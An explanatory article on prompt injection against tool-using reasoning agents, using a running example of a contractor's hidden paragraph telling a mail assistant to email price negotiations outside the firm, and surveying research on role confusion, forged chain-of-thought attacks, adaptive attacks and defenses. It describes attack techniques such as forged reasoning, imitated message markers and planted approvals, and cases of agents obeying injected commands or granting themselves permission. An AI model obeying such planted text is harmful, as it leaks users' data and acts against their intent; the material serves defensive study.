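# Prompt Injection Against Reasoning Models That Use Tools

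## What is a reasoning agent, and how does prompt injection reach it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them even though neither the software's developer nor its user asked it to. When language models only answered questions, the usual result was a wrong or embarrassing reply. Developers have since connected them to mailboxes, file stores, web browsers and command lines, so a sentence planted in a document can now make a model send a message or delete a file.

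Many of these products run on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write intermediate steps before their answer or action. The text of those steps is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and users often don't see it. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It reasons, sends a request to a piece of software, receives the result, and continues until it has finished the task.

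Suppose a project manager at a small firm asks an AI assistant every Friday for a summary of the week. The assistant can search and read the manager's email, open files in a shared folder, save a document and send email from the manager's address. Colleagues wrote most of what it reads, but one shared file, a delivery schedule, comes from an outside contractor. The contractor has added a paragraph asking any AI assistant that opens the file to email the firm's latest price negotiations to an outside address, and describes this as routine verification. The manager has never noticed the paragraph and only wants a summary.

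### One turn of the loop

Engineers call the program that surrounds the model a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) begins OpenAI's account of the harness behind Codex, its coding agent. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the core of this harness as a loop that takes user input and has the model generate either tool calls or a response.

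At the start of a turn, the mail assistant's harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model sees at one moment. It consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, and the owner's request. The model then generates a reasoning trace, which might include a plan to retrieve the week's mail and any files that changed since Monday. Next, it generates a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments, such as a mail search with start and end dates. Developers call this arrangement function calling.

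The model only produces the request and has no direct access to the mailbox. The harness runs the matching code with the owner's credentials, and that code may read a file on the same machine or contact an external API, an interface that lets one program use another's service. The harness converts the result to text and appends it to the context. Then the model runs again on the longer context, writes more reasoning, and produces another tool call or the finished summary.

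The contractor's paragraph enters when the harness returns a tool's results to the model. For example, if the assistant opens the delivery schedule on the third pass, the harness appends the whole file to the model's context, including the planted paragraph. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) also places the risk of hijacking at this step, because an agent feeds the results of its actions back to the model as additional context, and hostile text in that context can redirect what the agent does next.

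Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write the turn as a function. In slightly simplified notation:

Tₜ = A(S, U, Hₜ₋₁, Cₜ)

Here A is the agent, S the system instruction, U the user's request, Hₜ₋₁ the record of earlier tool calls and their results, and Cₜ the outside content retrieved at step t. The output Tₜ is either empty or a function paired with its arguments. For the mail assistant, a dangerous Tₜ would pair the send-mail function with an outside address and the text of the negotiations. The contractor does not control S, U or A but does control part of Cₜ, which affects the output because A takes all four inputs together.

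Planted text can last beyond a single step of the loop through the history term and the reasoning trace. Because of the history term, a file that the assistant opened on the third pass is normally still in the context on the ninth. When the context nears its maximum length, the harness has the model summarize everything so far and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction, and a planted instruction may well survive it. The reasoning trace can also come back as input. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give the hidden trace to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software can submit again later.

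The pattern predates reasoning models. ReAct, a 2022 method, prompted an ordinary language model to alternate between written reasoning and actions, with an observation from the environment after each action. Reasoning models do much the same after dedicated training, and at greater length.

### Roles, and a single stream of text

The context is one long sequence, so the harness labels each stretch of text with a role that shows who contributed it. In OpenAI's documentation of its harmony format, the roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool, which is also their order of precedence when instructions conflict. The result of a tool call carries the tool's name as its role. The assistant's chain of thought goes into a channel named "analysis", and its reply to the user goes into one named "final".

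The application, not the model, attaches these labels. In an early public version of its rules for model behavior, OpenAI (2024) specified that the application always sets the role field, while the model generates the content. That version also defined the user role as input from end users or, as a catch-all, data that the developer wanted to provide. A request and a pasted document could therefore carry the same label.

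Under the harmony ordering, the contractor's paragraph has the lowest rank, so the model should follow the owner's request instead. But respect for the ranking is a learned behavior, and the labels that mark rank are in the same sequence as the text they label. This arrangement is weak because of how models represent text.

Prompt injection resembles an older flaw in software that uses databases. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and careless programmers used to build those commands by inserting a visitor's input into a prewritten string. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a name field could delete a table. Programmers fixed the flaw with parameterized queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) saw that developers were building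 prompts the same way and wished for the same remedy, with one parameter for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for the two, and that instructions planted in the data field still worked on it. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that the remedy was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, on the current language model architecture.

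David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the distinction. A language model uses all of its input to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Training can teach it to favor some stretches of text over others, but no component inside it has the job of keeping commands and data apart. David C reports that many security professionals with web application experience miss this difference because they assume the two attacks are alike.

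### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. The mail assistant's owner might type a message meant to override the developer's instructions, perhaps to extract the confidential system prompt. In the notation above, this attack changes U. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else, which changes C. The contractor's paragraph is an example. NIST notes that the user is the person harmed in many indirect cases. Most of the serious risk to agents comes from indirect injection.

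*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes an exploit that could count as either direct or indirect injection. A website slips extra text into whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor then pastes the result into a chatbot. The text arrives in the user role, though an outsider wrote it. This is indirect injection if the definition depends on who the attacker is, and direct if it depends on which input changes. Who wrote the text matters more for judging harm, since the victim is again the innocent user.

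Jailbreaking is an attempt to make a model produce something its makers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this "prompt injection". The definitions in that post, preserved in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, say that jailbreaking attacks the model's safety filters, while prompt injection attacks an application that combines trusted and untrusted text. Under these definitions, an attack that doesn't involve such a combination isn't prompt injection. NIST draws the boundary differently, treating a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack and also describing it as something an attacker can inject. Figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers use the terms differently.

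The distinction matters for agents because refusal training targets the content of a request, and an injection can succeed with innocent content. Emailing a document is ordinary and permitted, and the owner may ask for it ten times a day. A model that refuses every forbidden request could still forward the price negotiations, because the only thing forbidden about the act is who asked for it.

In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI as "command injection", and a Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" the same month. Neither drew much notice. On September 11, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a sentence into French, instead obeyed an instruction inside the sentence, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day Willison called the attack "prompt injection", and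 the name stuck. Within the week, Twitter users were making a recruitment company's GPT-3 bot post absurd replies. All of these were direct attacks. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They argued that for a model with retrieval, processing untrusted text is comparable to running untrusted code. They also observed that an attacker may need to supply only a goal, since the model can work out the steps. This observation was qualitative, but it matters more now that agents plan and act over many steps.

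### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had licensed it to write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records.

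A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler, working as its programmers intended, wrote the output there. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to the file, even though the customer didn't, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's having authority from two sources, Tymshare and whoever ran it, with no way to specify which one it was using for each write. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. Under that scheme, the customer could not have directed the compiler to write to the billing file, because the customer had no capability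 for that file to pass to it.

The mail assistant is a deputy in this sense. It holds the owner's authority over the mailbox, and the contractor does not. The contractor's paragraph specifies a document to fetch and an address to send it to, and the assistant uses the owner's authority to do both. To the mail server, this is a valid request from the owner's account.

The analogy understates the problem for agents. Tymshare's customer could choose only the file name, because the compiler's code fixed everything else. An agent takes its whole course of action from text, so an attacker can choose the action as well as its target. David C argues on similar grounds that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". The practical advice is to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker the agent's tools, and to judge the worst outcome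 on that basis. This is a sensible upper bound for design, though how close real attacks come to it is an empirical question. Hardy's remedy can still help, because a harness can restrict what the send-mail function accepts, whatever call the model makes.

### The threat model

A threat model states what needs protecting, what the attacker can change and what the attacker wants. Ying and colleagues use a common threat model for agents, in which the attacker can change the inputs that reach the agent but not the model, the system instruction or the tools' code. NIST calls this ability resource control, meaning the ability to modify documents, web pages or other material that the system takes in while running.

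NIST groups the possible damage from indirect injection under privacy, integrity and availability. The mail assistant would fail on privacy if it leaked the price negotiations, on integrity if its summary left out the contractor's missed deadlines, and on availability if it spent Friday afternoon on a long, pointless task and delivered nothing. More is at risk when an agent writes software. Lecture slides from UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* list unsaved work, source code and its history, secrets such as access keys, outside accounts, and time and budget.

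OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyzes prompt injection using two terms from conventional security engineering, source and sink. A source is a place where an attacker can put text that will influence the system. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An attacker needs both. If the mail assistant's developer also gave it web access and a long-term memory, its sources would include the following:

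| Source | Who can write to it | How it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Anyone who knows the address | The assistant searches or opens the mailbox |
| Shared files and code repositories | Collaborators, contractors, contributors of code | The assistant opens a file or imports a package |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often anyone who can post a comment | The assistant runs a search or fetches a page |
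| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool | The harness loads them before the task begins |
| Stored memory | The assistant itself, after reading any of the above | The harness loads it in later sessions |

The rows differ in how much effort the attacker needs. Email takes the least, because the attacker can send text directly to a chosen victim. A web page works only if the assistant visits it, though Greshake and colleagues point out that the usual tricks for climbing search rankings can bring that about. They also found that Bing's sidebar assistant acted on page text that was invisible to the human reader, and they describe a two-stage attack in which a short planted instruction tells the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The model needs tool descriptions as guidance on how to act, so an outside supplier who writes one is already writing something close to instructions.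 Memory can give text a lasting influence after a single reading. If the assistant saves a note based on the contractor's paragraph, the note can return next Friday even after the contractor has deleted the file.

Sinks differ mainly in whether anyone can undo their effects. The UT Austin slides rank network uploads as the most severe, since no recovery tool can retract a disclosure, and edits inside a version-controlled folder near the bottom, since the owner can inspect and reverse them. By that measure, the assistant's send-mail function is its worst sink and saving a document is a mild one. The summary is also a sink, though an easy one to overlook, because the owner will read it and act on it. An attacker who wants only to hide a missed deadline can do so through the summary alone, so removing the send-mail function would not prevent the attack.

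Planted text does not have to look like an attack. OpenAI reports that the most effective real examples now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible pretexts, more than blunt commands to ignore previous instructions. The contractor's mention of routine verification is an example of such a pretext.

### What the attacker knows, and what a test then proves

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights, which are the numbers set during training. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. When the target is an agent, it also helps to know which tools the agent has, what their arguments look like, and what task the user will give it, which an attacker can guess exactly without knowing the weights.

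A case that OpenAI published shows how much the user's task can matter. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that used a businesslike email about restructuring materials. The email asked the reader's assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked 50% of the time in a test with one particular request, in which the user asked for deep research on the day's mail about a new employee process. The email closely matched that request, so the 50% is the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated conditions) for an attacker who has guessed the task well. The test did not measure how often the same email would work if the user asked about travel plans instead.

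The attacker's knowledge of the defense matters at least as much. Ying and colleagues built a second model that checks each proposed tool call, and they report that it cut the attack success rate to 0.65%. They tested it against seven hand-written attack templates, which they chose because such templates are practical and common in real exploits. But most of these attacks were too weak to show whether a defense works. When used for indirect injection with no defense in place, six of the seven templates succeeded in fewer than 4% of cases on AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The seventh succeeded in about 45%.

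An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the particular defense it faces. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, summarizes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper in which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses against injection and jailbreaking. Some of the attacks used reinforcement learning, with an attacking model that probed the defended system and learned from its replies over 32 sessions of five rounds each. Fixed attacks beat spotlighting, a defense that marks outside text so that the model can recognize it as data, 28% of the time, while automated adaptive attacks beat it 99% of the time. Against MELON, a defense that detects injections, fixed attacks never succeeded and adaptive ones succeeded 89% of the time. Success rates passed 90% for most of the defenses, and human contestants in a public competition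 beat all 12. Ying and colleagues had also tested spotlighting, and none of their seven fixed templates beat it in more than 1.33% of indirect cases. The rise from 28% to 99% within one study is a better measure of what adaptation adds than the gap between 1.33% and 99%, because the two studies differ in more than the attacker.

Few real attackers get 160 rounds of practice against a stranger's mail assistant, but they may not need to practice on the live target. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant and practice on their own account, and NIST notes that attacks developed on openly available models can transfer to closed ones. David C observes that an attacker who is still refining the text on the real target will probably cause failed tool calls that a defender can notice.

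What a test shows depends on both its result and how much the attacker is assumed to know. If an attacker who knows little succeeds, the danger is clear, because better-informed attackers will do at least as well. If that attacker fails, the test shows very little. Failure is strong evidence of safety when the attacker knows the model, the tools, the task and the defense. If such a well-informed attacker succeeds, the system has a vulnerability, but the test doesn't show who else could find it.

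The contractor is somewhere in the middle. The contractor can probably find out which assistant the firm uses, can buy the same product to learn its tools, and can guess that a project manager wants a weekly summary. But the contractor can't see the other mail, the hidden reasoning trace or the exact wording of the Friday request, and the only sign of failure may be a message that never arrives.

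## Why does a model obey text it was only meant to read?

The contractor's paragraph reaches the mail assistant under a tool label. If the model relied on that label, it would use the delivery dates in the file and ignore any instructions there. Developers train models to behave this way, but the training often fails. The most detailed explanation so far is that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds.

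### Two ways to resist an injection

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early language models learned to follow instructions but not to choose among conflicting ones. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed resolving such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages over user messages and user messages over tool outputs. If the firm's system prompt forbids mail to outside addresses and the project manager asks the model to send some, the model should follow the system prompt.

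The model's reasoning trace also has a role, and text in that role has unusual authority. A model reasons in order to act on its conclusions, so there is little reason for it to check them again. An outsider who could write text in that role would therefore gain more influence over the model than one who could only pose as the user.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model could resist an injection, following earlier work by Wang and colleagues. In role perception, the model recognizes that the contractor's paragraph is tool output and therefore can't give orders, whatever its wording. In attack memorization, the model recognizes a request to send confidential files to a stranger as something it learned to refuse in training. Both lead the model to resist a familiar attack, but only role perception can be relied on against a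 new one, because the contractor can reword the paragraph but can't change its label.

Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely mainly on memorization. They point to models that score almost perfectly on fixed tests but fail against people who revise their attacks, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found. Memorization could explain these failures, but a model could also fail this way if it identified the source correctly and followed the instruction anyway. To tell these explanations apart, Ye and colleagues examined the models' internals.

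### How role probes work

Each layer of a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. It computes a weighted sum of them for each possible answer and converts the sums into probabilities.

To train such a probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This gave about 1,250 sequences. Because the words were the same under every label, the probe could learn only how the label changed the hidden states. Ordinary conversations would not work because their labels and style are correlated. User messages read like questions or requests, for example, so the probe might learn to detect that style instead of the label. The researchers also added random filler so that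 the probe could not infer the label from its position in the text.

For a token t with hidden state hₜ, they define two scores:

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

Userness is the probe's estimate of the probability that a token is under a user label. CoTness, Toolness and Systemness are the same estimate for the reasoning, tool and system labels. Ye and colleagues treat these scores as measures of how the model perceives a token's source. "Perceives" here refers to a pattern in the hidden states and doesn't imply awareness.

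They first tried the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. Under the correct labels, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, and the user's text 3%. With every label removed, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation under a user label, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The probes had been trained only on the effects of labels, yet they responded to text that read like reasoning, whatever its label.

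In a larger test that more closely resembled the contractor's attack, Ye and colleagues measured the Userness of user messages from 200 real conversations, once under the correct user label and once under a tool label. If labels alone determined these scores, Userness under the tool label would be near zero and Toolness near 100%.

| Model | Userness, user label | Userness, tool label | Toolness, tool label |
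|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

User-style text still had 76–88% Userness under a tool label, which lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, meaning that untrusted text gains the authority of the role it imitates.

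Like style, a text's position and claims about its source can mislead a model. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabeled text near the start of the context scored close to 100% Systemness, while a correctly labeled system prompt 100 tokens in scored about 5%. Adding a sentence that attributed an injected command to the user raised the command's Userness.

### Forged reasoning

If a model identifies its own reasoning by style, an attacker should be able to get it to act on text that imitates that style. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they called CoT Forgery. A second language model writes a paragraph in the target's reasoning style that concludes a forbidden request is allowed, and the attacker adds the paragraph to a user message or a web page. The researchers allowed themselves one attempt per request and no access to the target's weights.

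They first used it to jailbreak models in chat, with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. The targets were six OpenAI models: the two gpt-oss models, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. Without the forgery, at most 4% of requests succeeded on any model. With it, more than 80% succeeded on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and 17–52% on the GPT-5 models. The attack also transferred to three models from other developers, succeeding 74–92% of the time.

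The agent version is closer to the mail assistant's situation. Ye and colleagues gave an agent a command line and a workspace containing a file of secrets, then asked it to summarize a Wikipedia page that contained a hidden command to upload the file. The command alone succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% of the time on every other model. Adding a paragraph of forged reasoning after the command raised the success rate to 56–70% across the models. An attempted upload counted as a success whether or not the file arrived, so the rate of completed theft may be lower. Each rate comes from 100 pages and has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Later studies have tried forged reasoning on other agents.

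Two variations on the chat attack help explain why it works. In the first, Ye and colleagues replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as that the request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt or had a lucky coin. The attack succeeded 60% of the time with absurd justifications and 63% with plausible ones. If it worked by persuasion, the absurd justifications should have made it much less successful. They made little difference, as we would expect if the model treated the forgery as a conclusion it had already reached.

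In the second variation, they removed the style by having a language model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose, with instructions to preserve its content. Success fell on all six models, from an average of 61% to 10%. Smaller edits, reported for gpt-oss-20b, had smaller effects. Turning the clipped, fragmentary syntax into standard sentences cut success to 26%. Replacing a single phrase typical of the model's reasoning, "The user", cut it to 42%. Changing "we" to other pronouns had little effect, leaving success at 58%.

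### Does confusion predict success?

Ye and colleagues next tested whether the probe scores, which they can compute before the model writes anything, predict which attacks work. They scored 626 chat attempts on gpt-oss-20b, half with the original forgeries and half with the rewritten ones. The original forgeries averaged 79% CoTness, higher than the 68% of the model's genuine reasoning, and the rewritten ones averaged 29%. When they grouped the attempts by CoTness, the attack success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

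This curve adds less evidence than it may seem to, because the attempts came from two populations and the rewriting had already lowered both CoTness and success. Much of the slope could reflect the gap between those populations.

In a more informative agent test, they wrote 212 short frames around one fixed command to upload a secrets file. Some frames stated plainly who was speaking, some imitated the message markers of other models, and some were filler unrelated to roles. They ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b and measured Userness on the command alone. The attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

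Userness predicts whether an attack succeeds even among frames that claim the same role. Ye and colleagues tested this because frames that claim to come from the user might be better attacks for other reasons and also have higher Userness. They fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of success, with Userness and the claimed role as predictors. The coefficient on Userness, measured from 0 to 1, was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30. Among frames that claimed the same role, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

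### What the experiments show about cause

The rewriting experiment is good evidence that style causes attacks to succeed, because Ye and colleagues changed the style and tried to keep everything else the same. They also claim that style works by changing the role the model assigns to the text. They measured that role with a probe but never changed it directly, so style could shift the probe score and help the attack by some separate route. For instance, removing the clipped phrases of a safety deliberation may also remove cues that the model learned to associate with permission, regardless of who wrote them.

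The rise from 0–2% to 56–70% shows that forged reasoning works on agents, but not how much of the rise is due to its style. The forged reasoning added both a justification and a style to the bare command, and Ye and colleagues tested absurd and rewritten versions only in chat.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, changed the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They defined role a little differently, as whether a command is an instruction to carry out or data to process, and estimated the direction in the hidden states that separates the two. Then they took pairs of prompts that call for different tools and copied only the component along that direction from one prompt's hidden state into the other's. In layers 18 to 22, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82–98% of cases, while copying everything except that component switched it in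 only 4–7%. On a separate set of attacks, reducing the component cut the success rate from 46% to 26% without lowering accuracy on harmless tasks.

This supports the middle step, in which an internal signal for role affects action. But the prompts in each pair were both genuine requests that required different tools, so the copying did not isolate a change of role. Yu and colleagues also found that a probe could detect role in earlier layers, where copying the same component never changed the choice. A probe can therefore find information where changing it does not affect the model's behavior.

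Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model conflicting system and user instructions and looked for directions in its hidden states that separated cases where it followed the system instruction from cases where it followed the user's. They then pushed the hidden states along each direction to try to make the model follow the system instruction. The direction that separated the cases best raised compliance only from 13% to 16%, while an average of four narrower probes raised it to 53%.

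### What four models can support

Willison (2026) took the paper as confirmation that models can't distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input, which he called "the bad news", but the evidence for the mechanism is narrower. Ye and colleagues probed four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. They couldn't probe o4-mini or GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't release those models' hidden states, so they infer role confusion in them from the success of the attack. Both tests linking probe scores to attack success used gpt-oss-20b, which was also the model most vulnerable to the plain injection.

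In a companion writeup, Ye and colleagues add that gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles unusually well. Every model they tested had a clear linear separation between user and assistant text, but fewer had a clear one for reasoning. The results on Userness may therefore generalize better than those on CoTness.

The validation test also doesn't establish whether a probe responds to style or to the role label. To be accepted, a probe had to identify roles in real, correctly labeled conversations, where style and label agree. Low Toolness doesn't prove that the model has lost track of the tool label, because the model might represent that label along another direction that these probes don't measure.

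Two studies that placed identical text under different labels show that labels affect models. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that an internal marker for the model's own messages follows the role label. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), changing only the label changed how often models explicitly flagged an error in the text. These results rule out the view that models ignore labels altogether, but they don't contradict Ye and colleagues, whose probes could not have learned anything if labels had no effect. The dispute is about how much a label counts when the style of the text suggests a different role.

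Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, tried a partial replication on two other open-weight models. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), they adapted the probes to measure Systemness and compared 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless inputs. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is guessing. On Qwen3.6-35B, it was 0.82 for attacks that succeeded and 0.63 for attacks that failed. On Gemma 4 26B, it was 0.80 and 0.76. The link between role scores and success appears outside gpt-oss, though weakly on Gemma. Gupta and Tembey caution that they measured a different role from the original study and had strengthened some attacks to make them succeed.

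### Do newer models track roles better?

Edelman and colleagues ran the closest follow-up, on models released since the original experiments. They point out that identifying the role of a piece of text is easy. The harness marks the start of each message with a special token that outside text can't contain, so a model only has to find the last such token and read the role after it. They proved that a transformer with two layers, far smaller than any commercial model, can do this. But training doesn't force a model to learn this rule, because in ordinary conversations guessing from style or trusting anything that looks like a message marker gives the same answers.

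To see which cues models use, researchers asked models whether a given snippet had come from a tool result. In one version, the content of a message suggested the wrong source. In the other, the content was random web text, and the only misleading cue was an imitation of the message markers. Misleading content almost never fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite tendency. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't give a stable ranking of the models, but they do show that style alone doesn't fully explain how models assign roles.

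When Edelman and colleagues combined both cues in one attack, it worked on every model they tested. In simulated office tasks, GPT-5.4 carried out requests planted in a tool result 96% as often as the same requests from the real user. The figure was about 100% for Claude Opus 5 and lowest for Claude Opus 4.8, at 63%. These tests left out the usual filtering of special characters in the attacker's text. With that filtering, in one common format, the figure was still about 83% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. In another format, the attack failed on Claude Opus 5. So some newer models still follow planted requests nearly as often as a user's when the imitation is good enough, although the format of the tool result can make a large difference.

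Edelman and colleagues also have evidence that injections succeed because models mistake their source. They asked two open-weight models who had sent each part of a tool result. The models misidentified the source of every injection that had succeeded, and of no other passage. This is hard to explain if the models identified the source correctly but disregarded the ranking.

Experiments on harmless conflicts suggest that models differ a great deal in which instruction they follow. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models incompatible instructions, such as two ways to format the same name. They kept the wording fixed and varied the order, the role and any written label. A policy placed first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later messages on every Qwen model, but won most of them on gpt-oss when the policy took effect.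 On all 14 models, with reasoning on or off, the same policy won less often in tool-choice and file-writing tasks when it was in the real system role than when it was in a user message under a heading that called it the operator's policy.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave models conflicting instructions and compared how often they followed one of them when it was in the system message with how often they followed it when both were in the user message. In the Gemma 4 family, the benefit of using the system message grew with model size, from none in the smallest model to 45 percentage points in the 31-billion-parameter one. Two Llama models followed the instruction less often when it was in the system message. Models can evidently get better at prioritizing the system message, at least within one family and for conflicts over formatting and style.

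Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust their own reasoning, because the models reject forgeries by writing that the text doesn't sound like their thinking. A model that does this is still judging the source by style, only more strictly. But Ye and colleagues give no measurements for this observation, and the reasons a model writes down may not be how it reached the decision.

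Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. The writeup describes a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as if the user had written it. An agent that waits for the user's permission before a risky step could then give itself that permission.

### What pattern recognition costs

Ye and colleagues argue that training models to spot each new attack, without role perception, would damage the roles themselves. A model that learns to treat text resembling reasoning as a possible forgery must also suspect its own reasoning, unless it can tell which text came from outside. It then spends effort checking whether its reasoning is its own and acts on it less reliably, so its written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what it will do. Attackers can also keep rewording an attack until it goes undetected.

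The same applies to a user's instructions. A mail assistant that has learned to distrust any request to send confidential files may refuse when the manager asks it to send the price negotiations to the firm's outside lawyer. The decision then depends on the model's judgment of what looks safe rather than on the manager. Ye and colleagues conclude that without real role perception, defense will remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game". Schneier (2026) relayed this conclusion to a wider security readership in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*.

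Edelman and colleagues found support for the claim that such learning is brittle. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist injections that rely on misleading content, and it then identified the source correctly in every test of that kind, including on injections it had not seen. It was still wrong every time an injection imitated its message markers. When they trained it against imitation markers instead, it was right every time on those and wrong every time on misleading content. The model had learned to discount one cue without learning to use the real marker to identify the source.

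The claim that hardening a model makes it distrust its own reasoning or its user has less support. Ye and colleagues argue for it but didn't measure the effect. Their argument also assumes that a model can't usefully tell where text came from. The four models in their table did respond to the tool label, if weakly, and a model with even a partial sense of source could be more suspicious of tool results than of user messages. Gupta and Tembey do cite one finding consistent with the argument. In a test called AgentDyn, Li and colleagues found that some defenses block outside instructions that would have helped with the user's task.

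That finding also shows a limit of role perception. If the manager asks the assistant to follow a checklist in the shared folder, the checklist arrives as tool output, and a model that never obeyed tool output would fail at the task. The model therefore has to work out both where an outside instruction came from and whether the user wants it followed. Yu and colleagues' definition of role depends on what the user asked for, which makes it closer to what an agent needs than the label alone.

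Recognizing an attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it either. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe detected the exposure in the model's hidden states. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action.

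## How can an attacker steer the model's reasoning?

A reasoning model acts on the conclusions in its trace, so text that changes the trace can change the action. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, measured this effect by writing sentences into the traces of three open-weight models. They asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a first-person reason to leave out an item that almost always appeared, such as Einstein. This reduced the chosen items' appearance from over 99% of answers to 7–14% for two Qwen3 models and 26–44% for DeepSeek-R1. An absurd reason, hatred of humans, worked about as well as a plausible one on the Qwen3 models and better on DeepSeek-R1.

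The contractor can't write into the mail assistant's trace. The delivery schedule arrives as a tool result, and the planted paragraph has to influence the reasoning that the model writes next. It could try to change four things:

| What the attack changes | What the paragraph supplies | What could happen on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | An extra task, presented as part of the summary | The assistant emails the price negotiations to an outsider |
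| The criteria for a decision | A rule about which deliveries count as late | The summary omits the contractor's missed deadlines |
| The belief that a check has already happened | A claim that someone approved the recipient, or put the file on hold | The assistant skips a check, or withholds the summary |
| The amount of reasoning | A long puzzle, or wording that makes every fact seem doubtful | The summary arrives late and costs more |

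Forged reasoning can serve any of these aims, because it is a way of presenting text.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes instruction integrity from judgment integrity. An agent has instruction integrity if every action traces back to an instruction from the real user. It has judgment integrity if its decisions follow from the user's objectives and not from irrelevant text planted in the data. Sending the negotiations to an outsider breaks instruction integrity. A summary that omits late deliveries breaks only judgment integrity, because the manager did ask for a summary.

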